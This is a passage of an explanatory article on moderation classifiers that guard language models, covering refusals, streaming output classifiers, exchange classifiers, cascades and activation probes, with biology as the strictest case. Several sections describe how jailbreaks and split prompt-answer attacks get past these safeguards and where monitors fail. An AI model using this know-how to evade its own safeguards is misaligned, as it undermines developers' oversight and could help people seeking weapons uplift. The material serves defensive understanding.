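# Moderation classifiers around language models: how they work, how they are evaded, and how they guard biology

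## The safeguards between a question and an answer

A moderation classifier is an AI system that scores text for prohibited content and can trigger a block. Companies that offer language models to the public, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run these classifiers alongside the model that writes the answers, and most users never notice them. When a student asks a chatbot how vaccines work, one or more classifiers will usually have scored the question, the answer or both by the time the last line appears. Companies also use classifiers with small, cheap models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a page for software developers, lists Claude Haiku 5.5 alongside the company's largest models as having safety classifiers that can decline a request.

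### Models, tokens and classifiers

A language model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by running enormous amounts of text through the network and adjusting them until it predicts the next piece of text well. The model reads and writes text in short pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one like "immunoglobulin" is several. The model produces an answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. Most products display tokens as they arrive, which engineers call streaming, so the student may be reading the first sentence about vaccines before the model has written the third. A safeguard that checked the whole answer before showing any of it would make the student wait until the model had finished.

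A second round of training turns this text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some of them. In a refusal, the model itself declines to help with a request, as it learned to do in that training. A refusal can be partial. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to refuse explicitly harmful requests, and to answer dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful applications) at a high level while leaving out the steps a novice would need.

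A classifier only sorts its inputs into categories, as an email filter separates spam from ordinary mail. It usually returns a score, and the company sets the threshold above which the system acts. Many moderation classifiers are language models adapted to classify a text instead of replying to it. They are generally much smaller than the model they guard, because they have to run on a very large share of the traffic.

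### One request from start to finish

An input classifier first scores the student's prompt, and a high enough score stops the request before the model writes anything. The input often includes more than the sentence the student typed. On Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of Anthropic's most capable public models, the checks also cover files, web search results, content from connected services and the product's memory, according to Anthropic's explanation for users, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A lecture handout attached to the question could therefore cause a block that the question alone would not.

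If the prompt passes, the model begins to answer, and it can refuse in the text it writes without any outside system intervening. Developers can easily confuse this kind of refusal with a classifier's block, because Anthropic's programming interface labels both "refusal". Anthropic tells developers that the two are distinct and supplies a second field that names the classifier responsible for a block.

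An output classifier can stop an answer while it is still being written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a classifier that produces a new score at every token. The score estimates, from the part written so far, whether the *complete* answer will be harmful. Once the score crosses a threshold, the system halts the stream and the rest never reaches the user. Anthropic's interface has been able to cut off answers this way since the Claude 4 models, according to the company's *Handle streaming refusals*.

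OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which a fast classifier first checks only whether a conversation touches biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If the classifier flags the conversation, a slower model trained to reason about safety rules classifies the generated response by threat type and blocks it if the risk is high. The vaccine question is about biology, so the first classifier might well flag it, but the second should let it through. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds a system that monitors patterns inside the main model as it writes. If those patterns suggest that harmful text is coming, the display pauses while a separate check examines the content, then resumes if the content is fine. The student would see a false alarm as a short pause.

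After a confirmed block, the user may see a notice, a half-finished answer, or a full answer from a less capable model, depending on the product. The last of these is called fallback.

Companies may still review the exchange after the student has received the explanation of vaccines. They run further classifiers over stored conversations, and Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that these can be more accurate than the live ones because they can use more computation when no user is waiting for a reply. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes summarising individual interactions and then analysing the summaries to find accounts whose activity looks harmful only when taken together. Because this kind of review needs records, Anthropic began requiring, when it released Fable 5 in June 2026, that all traffic on models of that class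 be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. The requirement is partly meant to catch attacks spread over many requests.

The last safeguard applies to the user's account. When OpenAI's filters block a biology answer, they also trigger an automated review, with human reviewers when needed. OpenAI may then suspend the account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. In most cases it first takes milder measures, among which it lists closer monitoring, a stricter blocking setting, and an invitation to apply for trusted access, which loosens safeguards for users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. If the student had asked through a study app built on OpenAI's model, the app's maker could have attached an identifier for each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the rest of the class.

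### Why a model that can refuse still gets a separate classifier

Refusal training usually works on people who ask plainly. The harder problem is jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model or its safeguards to allow what they are meant to block. When Anthropic published *Constitutional Classifiers* in 2025, researchers had been describing attacks of this general kind on neural networks for more than a decade, and the company still knew of no deep-learning model in production that fully resisted them. As of September 2026, OpenAI similarly expects any system based on deep learning to have some broadly effective jailbreaks, and it aims to make them hard to find.

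Refusal training is limited partly because it changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves its underlying capabilities in place, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, notes in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). A model that declines to explain something can usually still explain it, so a prompt that gets around the refusal can draw out the explanation.

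A second system with different weaknesses helps because a harmful request then has to get past both. As a hypothetical example, if one harmful request in a hundred gets past the model's refusal and one in a hundred gets past the classifier, then one in ten thousand gets past both, provided the two fail independently. If the same requests fool both, the figure stays at one in a hundred and the classifier adds nothing. Most of the classifier's benefit therefore depends on independence, which developers have to work to achieve. OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason. Even so, multiplying the failure rates overstates the protection against someone who keeps rewording a request, because that person is searching for the cases in which both layers fail.

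A separate layer also has a practical advantage, because a company can change it without changing the model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the general public with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and is available only to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. If the restrictions were only refusals trained into the weights, the company would need to train and maintain two models. New threats are also easier to deal with, since developers can retrain a small classifier much faster than a large model.

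Every classifier adds computation, may delay the answer, and will sometimes block a student who has done nothing wrong. The Forum also asks whether monitoring should add to refusals or partly replace them, which developers have not settled. A malicious user who is refused outright learns that the attempt failed, and may then try something else that is harder to detect.

### Universal jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks work on one question but fail on the next. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach, possibly automated, that reliably bypasses safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and yields highly detailed, specific harmful information. They say it effectively turns the guarded model into one without safeguards.

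Developers fear this kind most because they expect that building a biological weapon, like learning immunology, would take many answers. One answer about vaccines helps the student, but passing the exam takes weeks of follow-up questions, many of them about whatever the student got wrong the day before. Anthropic and OpenAI both think a person without expertise would need similarly sustained help to build a biological weapon. Anthropic expects such a project to require dozens of queries over weeks or months. OpenAI expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help with problems at several stages, so it is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer.

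Sharma and colleagues argue that a universal jailbreak offers the most uplift, the term for how much a tool adds to what a person could do without it, because it meets three of a novice's needs. Novices cannot check scientific claims themselves, so a method that produces good answers only occasionally is of limited use to them. They also need help with most of the steps, and they need specifics that a general account of the subject, such as an encyclopedia entry, does not provide.

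Universal jailbreaks also spread. Finding one may take a skilled person a long time, but once the finder publishes it, people with no skill can use it. Anthropic treats this as the most important case to defend against. The company considers it likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, so its stated goal for Fable 5's classifiers is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to develop that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Log review and account bans matter a good deal here, because the company uses them to catch attackers whom the classifiers have only slowed down.

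The weak point in this reasoning is the premise that harm takes sustained help. If a short exchange were enough, for instance because it produced a good plan that a person could carry out alone, a narrow jailbreak would do real damage and the focus on universal ones would be misplaced. Anthropic acknowledges that it protects less well against such threats. It judges them less likely than the ones it has concentrated on, but says it is uncertain about this. Jailbreaks also vary in how universal they are. A jailbreak can work on half the questions in a domain, or on nearly all of them with much of the detail missing, and the uplift varies accordingly.

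### What classifiers look for, and why biology is the strictest case

Weapons are a small part of what moderation classifiers screen for. Companies also use them to detect harassment, hate, sexual content involving children, encouragement of self-harm, spam, fraud and malicious software. Anthropic runs several classifiers, each for a specific type of harm, and OpenAI (2025) applies classifiers to images and audio as well as text. When a classifier flags a likely attempt to generate spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the model's prompt to steer the answer. It stops the response altogether only in a narrow set of cases.

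On Anthropic's most capable public models, the blocking classifiers cover offensive hacking, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and a few topics in AI development. The biology block was the broadest. Anthropic deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives three reasons: the worst outcome, help with a biological weapon, could be catastrophic; the company's own assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant uplift; and good uses of biology are unusually hard to tell from bad ones by reading the request.

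Vaccines illustrate the last point. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from. The student's question about how vaccines work is harmless, but it can lead to questions about producing and handling viruses, which a vaccine developer and a weapon-maker might word the same way. People who intend harm know this and can present their work as ordinary research. A classifier that reads only the text cannot check who is asking, so the company has to choose how much legitimate biology to block along with the dangerous part.

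Cybersecurity raises much the same problem, and it now drives OpenAI's heaviest precautions. GPT-6 Astra is the company's first model to reach the highest risk level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, and it has not reached that level in biology. But developers can often patch a software flaw after someone exploits it, and no comparable fix exists for a pathogen that has begun to spread.

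The first Fable 5 classifier was so broad that in June 2026 a student's question about how vaccines work had a good chance of going to an older, less capable model. Anthropic narrowed the classifier in August, and Fable itself should now answer most questions that people ask in order to learn biology. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still largely go to the older model.

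## How a moderation classifier is made

The classifier that sends a virology question to an older model learned to do so from examples. Before training, people had to define in writing what counts as dangerous, then find or produce both dangerous and harmless texts. Much of a classifier's quality depends on these steps.

### From a policy to labelled examples

Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) described the traditional method in detail in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They built OpenAI's Moderation endpoint, a web service that takes text from a developer and returns a score for each kind of prohibited content.

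"A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World" starts from a policy that divides undesired content into five categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. The first three also have grades of severity, including one for content that touches the subject but is allowed, such as sex education or hate speech quoted in order to comment on it. These grades reduce disagreement among annotators, who would otherwise have to guess whether such a quotation counts as "hateful" or "not hateful".

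Finding examples is hard because harmful traffic is rare. Only 0.04% of the prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hateful threats. At the self-harm rate, annotators would have to read about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 examples. The team instead used active learning, in which a preliminary classifier scores a large sample of real traffic and annotators label the texts with high scores, the texts with the most uncertain scores, and a random selection that keeps the data representative. This found up to 22 times as many undesired texts as random sampling. For categories with almost no examples to start from, the team used GPT-3, an early language model, to write some.

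Annotators make mistakes, but their overall rate of agreement with an auditor is not a useful measure of them. Nearly all texts are harmless, so an annotator who marked everything harmless would agree with the auditor almost every time. Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately, using texts that annotators had marked as undesired and texts that the model scored as likely to be undesired. They also split the training data in two, trained a model on each half, and used it to score the other half. Where the model and the label disagreed, an auditor checked a sample of the labels.

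The training data also need harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. An early version of the classifier rated the bare phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence. To fix this, the team wrote insulting sentence templates and filled in the subject with either a group of people or an object, such as a blanket. Only the sentences about people are hateful, so the classifier has to learn that neither the insult nor the name of the group is enough by itself. Adding about 69,000 of these sentences raised the classifier's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where the score measures accuracy across all thresholds and 1 is perfect. A biology classifier also needs harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, or it will learn to treat the word "virus" as dangerous.

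More synthetic text did not always help. The classifier got worse when the team added twice as many machine-written, automatically labelled examples as the labelled examples it already had.

### Training, thresholds and scores

During training, the classifier scores each example, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to bring the score closer to the label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that a traditional classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the blocked examples have in common. If the company changes a rule, it has to relabel the affected examples and retrain the classifier.

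The developers then choose a threshold. A lower one catches more harmful texts and also blocks more harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful. Most published comparisons combine the two into a single number, the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A classifier with 90% precision and 60% recall has an F1 of 72%. This score depends heavily on how much of the test set is harmful. A hypothetical classifier that catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would have a precision of about 99% on a test set that is half harmful. On a million real prompts of which 0.04% are harmful, it would catch 360 harmful prompts and wrongly flag almost 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 3.5%. A high F1 on a public benchmark is therefore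 weak evidence of how well a classifier would perform on a company's traffic.

### Guards that take the policy as an input

*Llama Guard* (2023), a paper from Meta, used a general language model with 7 billion parameters in place of a purpose-built classifier. Meta trained the model to classify both prompts and answers, and released its weights. The list of prohibited categories is part of the model's input, so a developer can edit it. Llama Guard matched or beat the moderation tools then available on two existing tests, and many later guards follow its design.

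A model whose categories can be edited may still apply unfamiliar ones badly. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this at the gaming platform Roblox, whose 25 categories include soliciting donations and directing users to other sites. On a test set built from those rules, a later version of Llama Guard had an F1 of 3.5%, while Roblox's own 8-billion-parameter model, Roblox Guard 1.0, reached 79.6%.

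Nandwana and colleagues relied mostly on synthetic data to train Roblox Guard. They gave a language model the policy document and had it write prompts that try to get around the rules. Three other models answered the prompts, and further models judged whether each exchange broke the policy. Together with public data, this made 384,233 training examples. When the team trained on the public data alone, F1 on the Roblox test fell to 20.3%. Roblox Guard outscored other guards on this test, but it had an advantage because they had never trained on Roblox's policy. On OpenAI's 2022 test set, Llama Guard did better, scoring 79.4% to Roblox Guard's 70.3%.

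In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models (their parameters are public) with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. A developer supplies a policy and a text, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The developer can change the policy without retraining the model. The reasoning takes time and computation, and OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate.

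OpenAI tested the models by giving them several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. This scoring can produce low figures even when a model is usually right on each policy. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time.

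Later work has tried to make such guards follow the supplied rules more closely and reason less. *SingGuard* (2026) describes training on examples in which the same content has different labels under different rules, so the guard can't label them correctly from a general sense of harm alone. The guard also has a fast mode that returns a verdict directly and a slow mode that works through the rules one by one. *LPG* (2026) reports that writing out the reasoning makes a guard more than ten times slower.

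In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to predict how difficult each judgement will be and to reason only about the hard ones. They compared it with other guards on the same hardware. The F1 scores below are averages over six test sets, one of which they built. WildGuard is an open guard from 2024.

| Guard | Average F1 | Seconds per text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 74.6% | 0.83 |
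| WildGuard (7 billion) | 78.7% | 1.44 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), low reasoning | 90.5% | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), high reasoning | 82.0% | 62.97 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 89.3% | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning only where needed | 90.3% | 7.45 |

Reasoning helped very little here. AdaGuard gained one point but took nearly three times as long, and gpt-oss-safeguard did considerably worse when it reasoned at length. Eight seconds is also too long to delay every message in a chat. OpenAI limits the delay by running its internal reasoning model, Safety Reasoner, only on texts that a fast classifier has flagged, and sometimes runs it in the background. Even so, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of OpenAI's launches.

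### Small encoders

Most of the guards above are decoders, the type of model that writes text one token at a time. An encoder processes the whole text at once, interpreting each word in the context of all the others, and outputs scores instead of sentences. Because it does not have to write anything, it can be much smaller and faster.

GLiGuard, from Fastino Labs, is an encoder with 0.3 billion parameters (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026, *GLiGuard*). Its input lists the names of the tasks and labels before the text. In a single pass, the model can judge whether a prompt is safe, whether an answer is safe or is a refusal, which of 14 kinds of harm is present, and which of 11 kinds of jailbreak the user is attempting. Its average F1 was 87.7% on prompts and 82.7% on answers. The best of the larger guards, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 89.4% and 84.1%. In one speed test,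 GLiGuard processed 133 texts per second, compared with 8.2 for an 8-billion-parameter guard. It took 26 milliseconds on a short text, compared with 426 for the larger model.

GLiGuard has a weakness that matters for biology and doesn't show in the averages. On a set of answers designed to catch guards that over-block, it scored 74.3%, while WildGuard scored 94.7%. Zaratiana and colleagues read through the errors and found that GLiGuard often flagged harmless prompts containing an alarming word and missed harmful requests wrapped in long fictional stories. Many of the other apparent errors came from questionable labels. Some benchmarks include fragments of longer conversations, such as "Yes, that is the one", labeled "unsafe". A difference of a point or two between guards on these benchmarks probably means little.

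*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Na trained the same 1.24-billion-parameter decoder twice on the same 127,465 examples, once to write its reasoning before the verdict and once to give only the verdict. The F1 score was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs, which suggests that the verdict was usually determined before the model began to reason. An encoder with 0.395 billion parameters scored 82.9% with roughly a hundredth of the computation. It also caught far more harmful texts when Na allowed very few false positives. The reasoning guard's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely.

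Na suggests that either moderation does not need reasoning or the benchmarks are too easy for reasoning to help. The second explanation is quite plausible. The benchmarks mostly cover general harms such as violence, hate and crime, and they do not show whether reasoning helps to distinguish a vaccine developer's question from a weapon-maker's.

### Anthropic's constitution and the data it yields

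Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers of January 2025 combine written rules with a trained classifier. The rules form a classifier constitution, a plain-language list of allowed and blocked content from which Anthropic generates the training data. (Anthropic also uses the word "constitution" for the document that describes Claude's character, which is a different text.)

Sharma and colleagues published an example that covers chemical weapons. Its harmful part lists topics such as acquiring restricted chemicals or scaling up their production. Its harmless part is much longer and begins with ordinary chemistry, such as school lessons, common medicines and cooking. It also lists crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier is meant to detect only chemical weapons. The remaining entries have nothing to do with chemistry or crime, and some are deliberately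 worded like the harmful ones, such as scaling up production in agriculture or developing a release system for a computer program. They serve the same purpose as the blanket in OpenAI's templates.

The harmless list makes the classifier better at stopping attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that including the data generated from it improved robustness by more than 40%. This is because if a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, the developers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students, and more attacks then get through.

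To turn the rules into data, the team used a helpful-only model, which Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but had not trained to refuse. This model wrote questions for every category in the constitution, then wrote both harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removed any refusals, because a refusal labeled as harmful would teach the classifier that refusals are harmful.

The team then varied the examples by translating them into other languages, paraphrasing them, changing the standing instructions that accompany a prompt, and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, often combining several of these changes. Each example keeps its meaning and its label, so the classifier learns not to depend on the wording. Larger classifiers were generally more robust, as were those trained on more data or more kinds of variation. Finally, the team added a fixed pool of harmless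 questions and answers from contractors to limit false positives.

An earlier prototype was also trained on attacks generated by a language model. The team left these out of the later version because the supposedly harmless examples among them were too close to the blocked categories, which made the boundary between allowed and blocked content less clear.

### Scoring the prompt and the unfinished answer

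Anthropic trained two classifiers on these data. Both started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's small model, that had not yet been trained as an assistant. Starting from the finished assistant gave worse results. Sharma and colleagues suspect that the assistant had already learned a broader idea of harm, which might include any discussion of explosives, and that this interfered with the narrow rules of the constitution.

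The input classifier has the simpler task because it can read the whole prompt before the answer begins. It receives the prompt inside a description of the task and gives its verdict by predicting the next word, which language models can already do. The team also trained it to block prompts that try to arrange a disguised answer, one that nobody could understand without seeing the prompt. The output classifier reads only the answer, so it would probably miss such answers. Anthropic's later exchange classifiers address this gap more directly by reading the prompt and the answer together.

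The output classifier has to judge an answer that is still incomplete. Sharma and colleagues added a small component to the language model, called a value head, that turns the model's internal state at each token into a number between 0 and 1. For an answer of T tokens with the label y (1 if the complete answer is harmful, 0 if not), training minimises

L = λ · L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1, …, T

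Here p_t is the estimate, after t tokens, that the complete answer will be harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that is close to zero when p_t is near y and grows steeply as p_t approaches the wrong label. L_NTP is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next token. It helps keep the model from fitting the training labels too closely, and λ sets its weight.

Every partial answer thus gets the same label as the complete answer. Many harmful and harmless answers open with the same few words, and from those words the classifier can only estimate how often such an opening leads to a harmful answer. As the answer becomes more specific, the score can move towards 0 or 1.

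Streaming adds a complication, since the system cannot undo a decision to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores on four successive tokens are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2. The answer stops at the third token, and the fall to 0.2 comes too late to matter. The team therefore wanted to train on the highest score so far, which in this example would be 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.7. A brief spike in a harmless answer then incurs a penalty at every later token, which teaches the classifier to wait until it is confident. Training only on the maximum is unstable, however, because each update learns from just the highest-scoring token. The team began with the plain scores, s_t, and moved gradually to the running maximum:

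p_t = (1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

Predicting a verdict as the next word was more accurate for answers as well as prompts, but the value head made streaming simpler to build.

### The automated test

The team tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and chose the pair that stopped the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within fixed limits. On multi-turn conversations from a public collection, for example, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point to the false-positive rate. The team then tested the system with about 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. These attacks were unusually strong because the team had discarded prompts that failed even against a model without refusal training. An attack counted as successful if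 the answer addressed the question and covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unguarded model's answer, including at least two harmful ones.

Sharma and colleagues found that 86% of the attacks got past Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it relied on its own refusals, compared with 4.4% when the classifiers were added. The classifiers also did better than a larger model that was only prompted to do the same task, even when the prompt included 32 worked examples.

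If a classifier blocks an answer only near the end, the user may already have seen the dangerous part. To check for this, the team cut off each blocked answer at the token where the score crossed the threshold and had a language model examine the text a user would have seen. In 1.17% of the attacks, that text was harmful.

The classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of computation, based on token prices and a sample of real conversations. In that sample, the input averaged about 19,000 tokens and the answer about 600, so most of the extra cost comes from running a second model on the input.

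In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. But most of those users were presumably not asking about chemistry. In 1,000 public conversations that did concern chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% beyond those the model itself refused. They wrongly blocked 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions for scientists, against 1.5% of an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that the small ones could not interpret the hard questions well enough.

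### What synthetic tests leave out

A synthetic test measures resistance only to attacks that the testers thought of. To address this, Sharma and colleagues set aside 5,681 attempts that used techniques absent from the varied training data, including some new ones. But the same team devised both the attacks and the defence, and a fixed list of prompts doesn't capture how a person rewords a blocked request and tries again. In the automated test, no single technique got answers to all ten questions, but when Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, one participant found a universal jailbreak.

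Such a test can mislead. The output classifier did better on the unfamiliar attacks than on the familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues think this is partly because many of the new attacks also damaged the guarded model's answers, and the garbled text looked suspicious. Also, only the prompts used unfamiliar techniques, so the answers were not new in the same way. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would catch an attack that produces the fluent, well-organised answer a novice would need.

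Automatic grading is another source of error because the graders sometimes failed to distinguish general knowledge from specific instructions for causing harm. Some of the counted successes may therefore be harmless, and some dangerous answers may have gone uncounted. If a constitution and the test questions both omit a dangerous topic, the score will not reveal the gap in the policy.

### Why the rules can change faster than the model

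Developers update a constitutional classifier by editing the rules, generating new examples, retraining, resetting the threshold and repeating the tests. Software does most of this. They might do it to counter a new kind of attack, or to narrow a block that catches too many students, as Anthropic did with biology in August 2026. Sharma and colleagues adapted their classifiers several times during development as they noticed weaknesses, without collecting any new examples by hand. In preliminary experiments, they also reduced false positives by finding harmless topics that the previous version had blocked and adding them to the constitution.

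Changing the main model's refusals is slower for reasons beyond its size. The weights that produce refusals also produce everything else the model does, so a company that changes them has to check that the model still writes code and explains immunology as well as before. The change may also not apply to other kinds of input. When Sharma and colleagues tried to train a model to resist attacks that had already succeeded, the training did not reliably transfer, for example from ordinary text to code. By contrast, a bad classifier update can at worst block too much or too little, and the company can go back to the previous version.

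Guards that take the policy as an input are faster still to update, because the developers only have to edit a document. OpenAI can change Safety Reasoner's policies in less time than retraining a classifier would take. When the company launches a new model, it often starts with strict rules and adjusts them as it learns what the actual risks are. It suggests, though, that training a dedicated classifier may be worth the extra time for a complex risk.

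## Reading the whole exchange and the model's internal activations

Revising the rules does not help if the classifier reads only part of the conversation. Suppose a model replies, "Yes, but use twice as much and leave it overnight." This is sensible advice about bread dough but might be dangerous about something else, and the reply alone doesn't show which. The output classifier in Anthropic's 2025 system scored replies without the prompt. The input classifier ran before the answer existed, so it scored only the prompt. Testers got past both classifiers with prompts and answers that looked harmless separately.

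Sharma and colleagues redesigned the system in a second paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), whose first authors are Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei. They first gave the classifier both sides of the conversation, which took more compute, and then spent most of their effort reducing the compute required.

### Exchange classifiers

The resulting exchange classifier first scores the prompt alone, as an input classifier does. Then, as the model writes its answer, the classifier scores the new tokens in batches, using the prompt and the earlier part of the answer as context. Processing a long prompt again for every batch would take a lot of computation, so the system stores the classifier's intermediate results for the earlier text and reuses them.

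This required no new training method, because the team's existing input classifier, adapted from Claude 3.5 Haiku, also worked well on whole exchanges. They compared it with a rebuilt version of the 2025 pair, in which a smaller model read the answers. The exchange classifier used the larger model for everything and needed about 50% more compute. Testers found serious weaknesses in it less than half as often per attempt, and the flag rate (the share of traffic blocked, rightly or wrongly) fell from 0.073% to 0.038%.

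An exchange classifier still reads only one conversation, so the company must rely on later review of stored records to catch a project spread over several. More context also doesn't reveal who is asking. Because the classifier is much smaller than the model it guards, it may fail to interpret an answer that the larger model could write and an expert could follow.

### Cascades and their cost

In a cascade, a cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more accurate one. If the first stage costs c1 per exchange, the second costs c2, and a share p of the traffic goes on to the second stage, the average cost per exchange is

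cost = c1 + p × c2

Sharma and colleagues built a cascade from two exchange classifiers. They adapted the second stage from Claude Haiku 4.5 and used an internal model at about a third of the cost for the first. About 10% of traffic reached the second stage. With c2 set to 1, this gives

cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The cascade therefore uses about 43% as much compute as running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 33 of those 43 percentage points, or about 77% of the cascade's compute. Halving the share of escalated traffic would save only 5 points, while halving the first stage's compute would save 17.

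Compared with the original exchange classifier, the measured reduction in compute was larger, a factor of 5.4, because the newer second stage used about a third as much compute. Multiplying this threefold reduction by the smaller one described earlier would give a factor of about 7. The difference may come from rounding in the published figures or from compute that the simple formula leaves out.

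A false positive in the first stage uses some extra computation but does not block anyone, so the team could set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks they had collected from earlier tests. OpenAI's two-stage biology monitor also relies on a first stage that can tolerate false positives, although its first stage flags a topic and Anthropic's flags signs of harm.

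First-stage misses are more serious because the missed exchanges never reach the second stage. If the first stage catches 95% of harmful exchanges, the cascade cannot catch more than 95%, however accurate the second stage is.

### From activations to a score

The first stage used most of the computation, so the team looked for one that needed less. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Later layers use these numbers, and the system normally discards them once the answer is complete. An activation probe is a very small classifier that reads the activations instead of the text. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had already found that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of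 the main model, with almost no extra computation.

The probe first computes a score for each token:

z_t = w · a_t + b

Here a_t is the list of activations at token t, with the lists from all the layers joined end to end. The probe has one learned weight for each activation, and w is the list of these weights. The dot means that the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b, also learned, shifts every score up or down. The sigmoid function σ then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

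p_t = σ(z_t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_t))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a score of 3 becomes 0.95, and a score of −4 becomes 0.02.

Scores for single tokens are erratic, and in a streaming system one high score is enough to stop an answer. The team therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of the last M tokens:

z̄_t = (1/M) · Σ z_k, summed over k = t − M + 1, …, t

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. If one token scores 12 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.1 and the answer continues. In live use, the system replaces the window with an exponential moving average, which mixes a fixed share of the newest score with the previous average, so it stores one number instead of sixteen.

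The training labels cause a harder problem. As in the 2025 system, each label y describes the complete text, here the whole exchange. Two exchanges might open with the same harmless paragraph about how cells copy DNA, and only one might later turn harmful. Ordinary training pushes the paragraph's score towards 1 in the exchange that turns harmful and towards 0 in the other. If such cases are equally common, the best compromise is 0.5. A probe that gives a harmless paragraph a middling score is already closer to the blocking threshold, so it will stop more students who only wanted to know how cells copy DNA.

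The team solved this by changing how much each token counts in training:

L = Σ α_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), summed over all tokens t

α_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_k / τ), summed over all tokens k

BCE is again the penalty for a probability far from the label. The weight α_t is the token's share of the total penalty. The shares add up to 1, and the highest-scoring tokens get most of the penalty. The temperature τ controls how unequal the shares are. When τ is near zero, almost all of the penalty falls on the highest-scoring token, and when τ is very large, all tokens count equally. The team used τ = 1.

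This weighting barely penalizes low scores before the harm appears, but it penalizes a confident false alarm almost in full. Suppose three tokens have averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3, and the first two come from a harmless opening. With τ = 1, the third token gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the total penalty is about 0.06, so the probe can keep scoring the opening as harmless. Equal weights would give a penalty of 2.7, nearly all of it from the opening. If the exchange is harmless, the third score is a false alarm, and the penalty is about 3.0, compared with 1.0 under equal weights.

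Averaging and weighting each improved the probe, and the combination did best. It also did better than the running-maximum method from the 2025 paper.

### What a probe costs and adds

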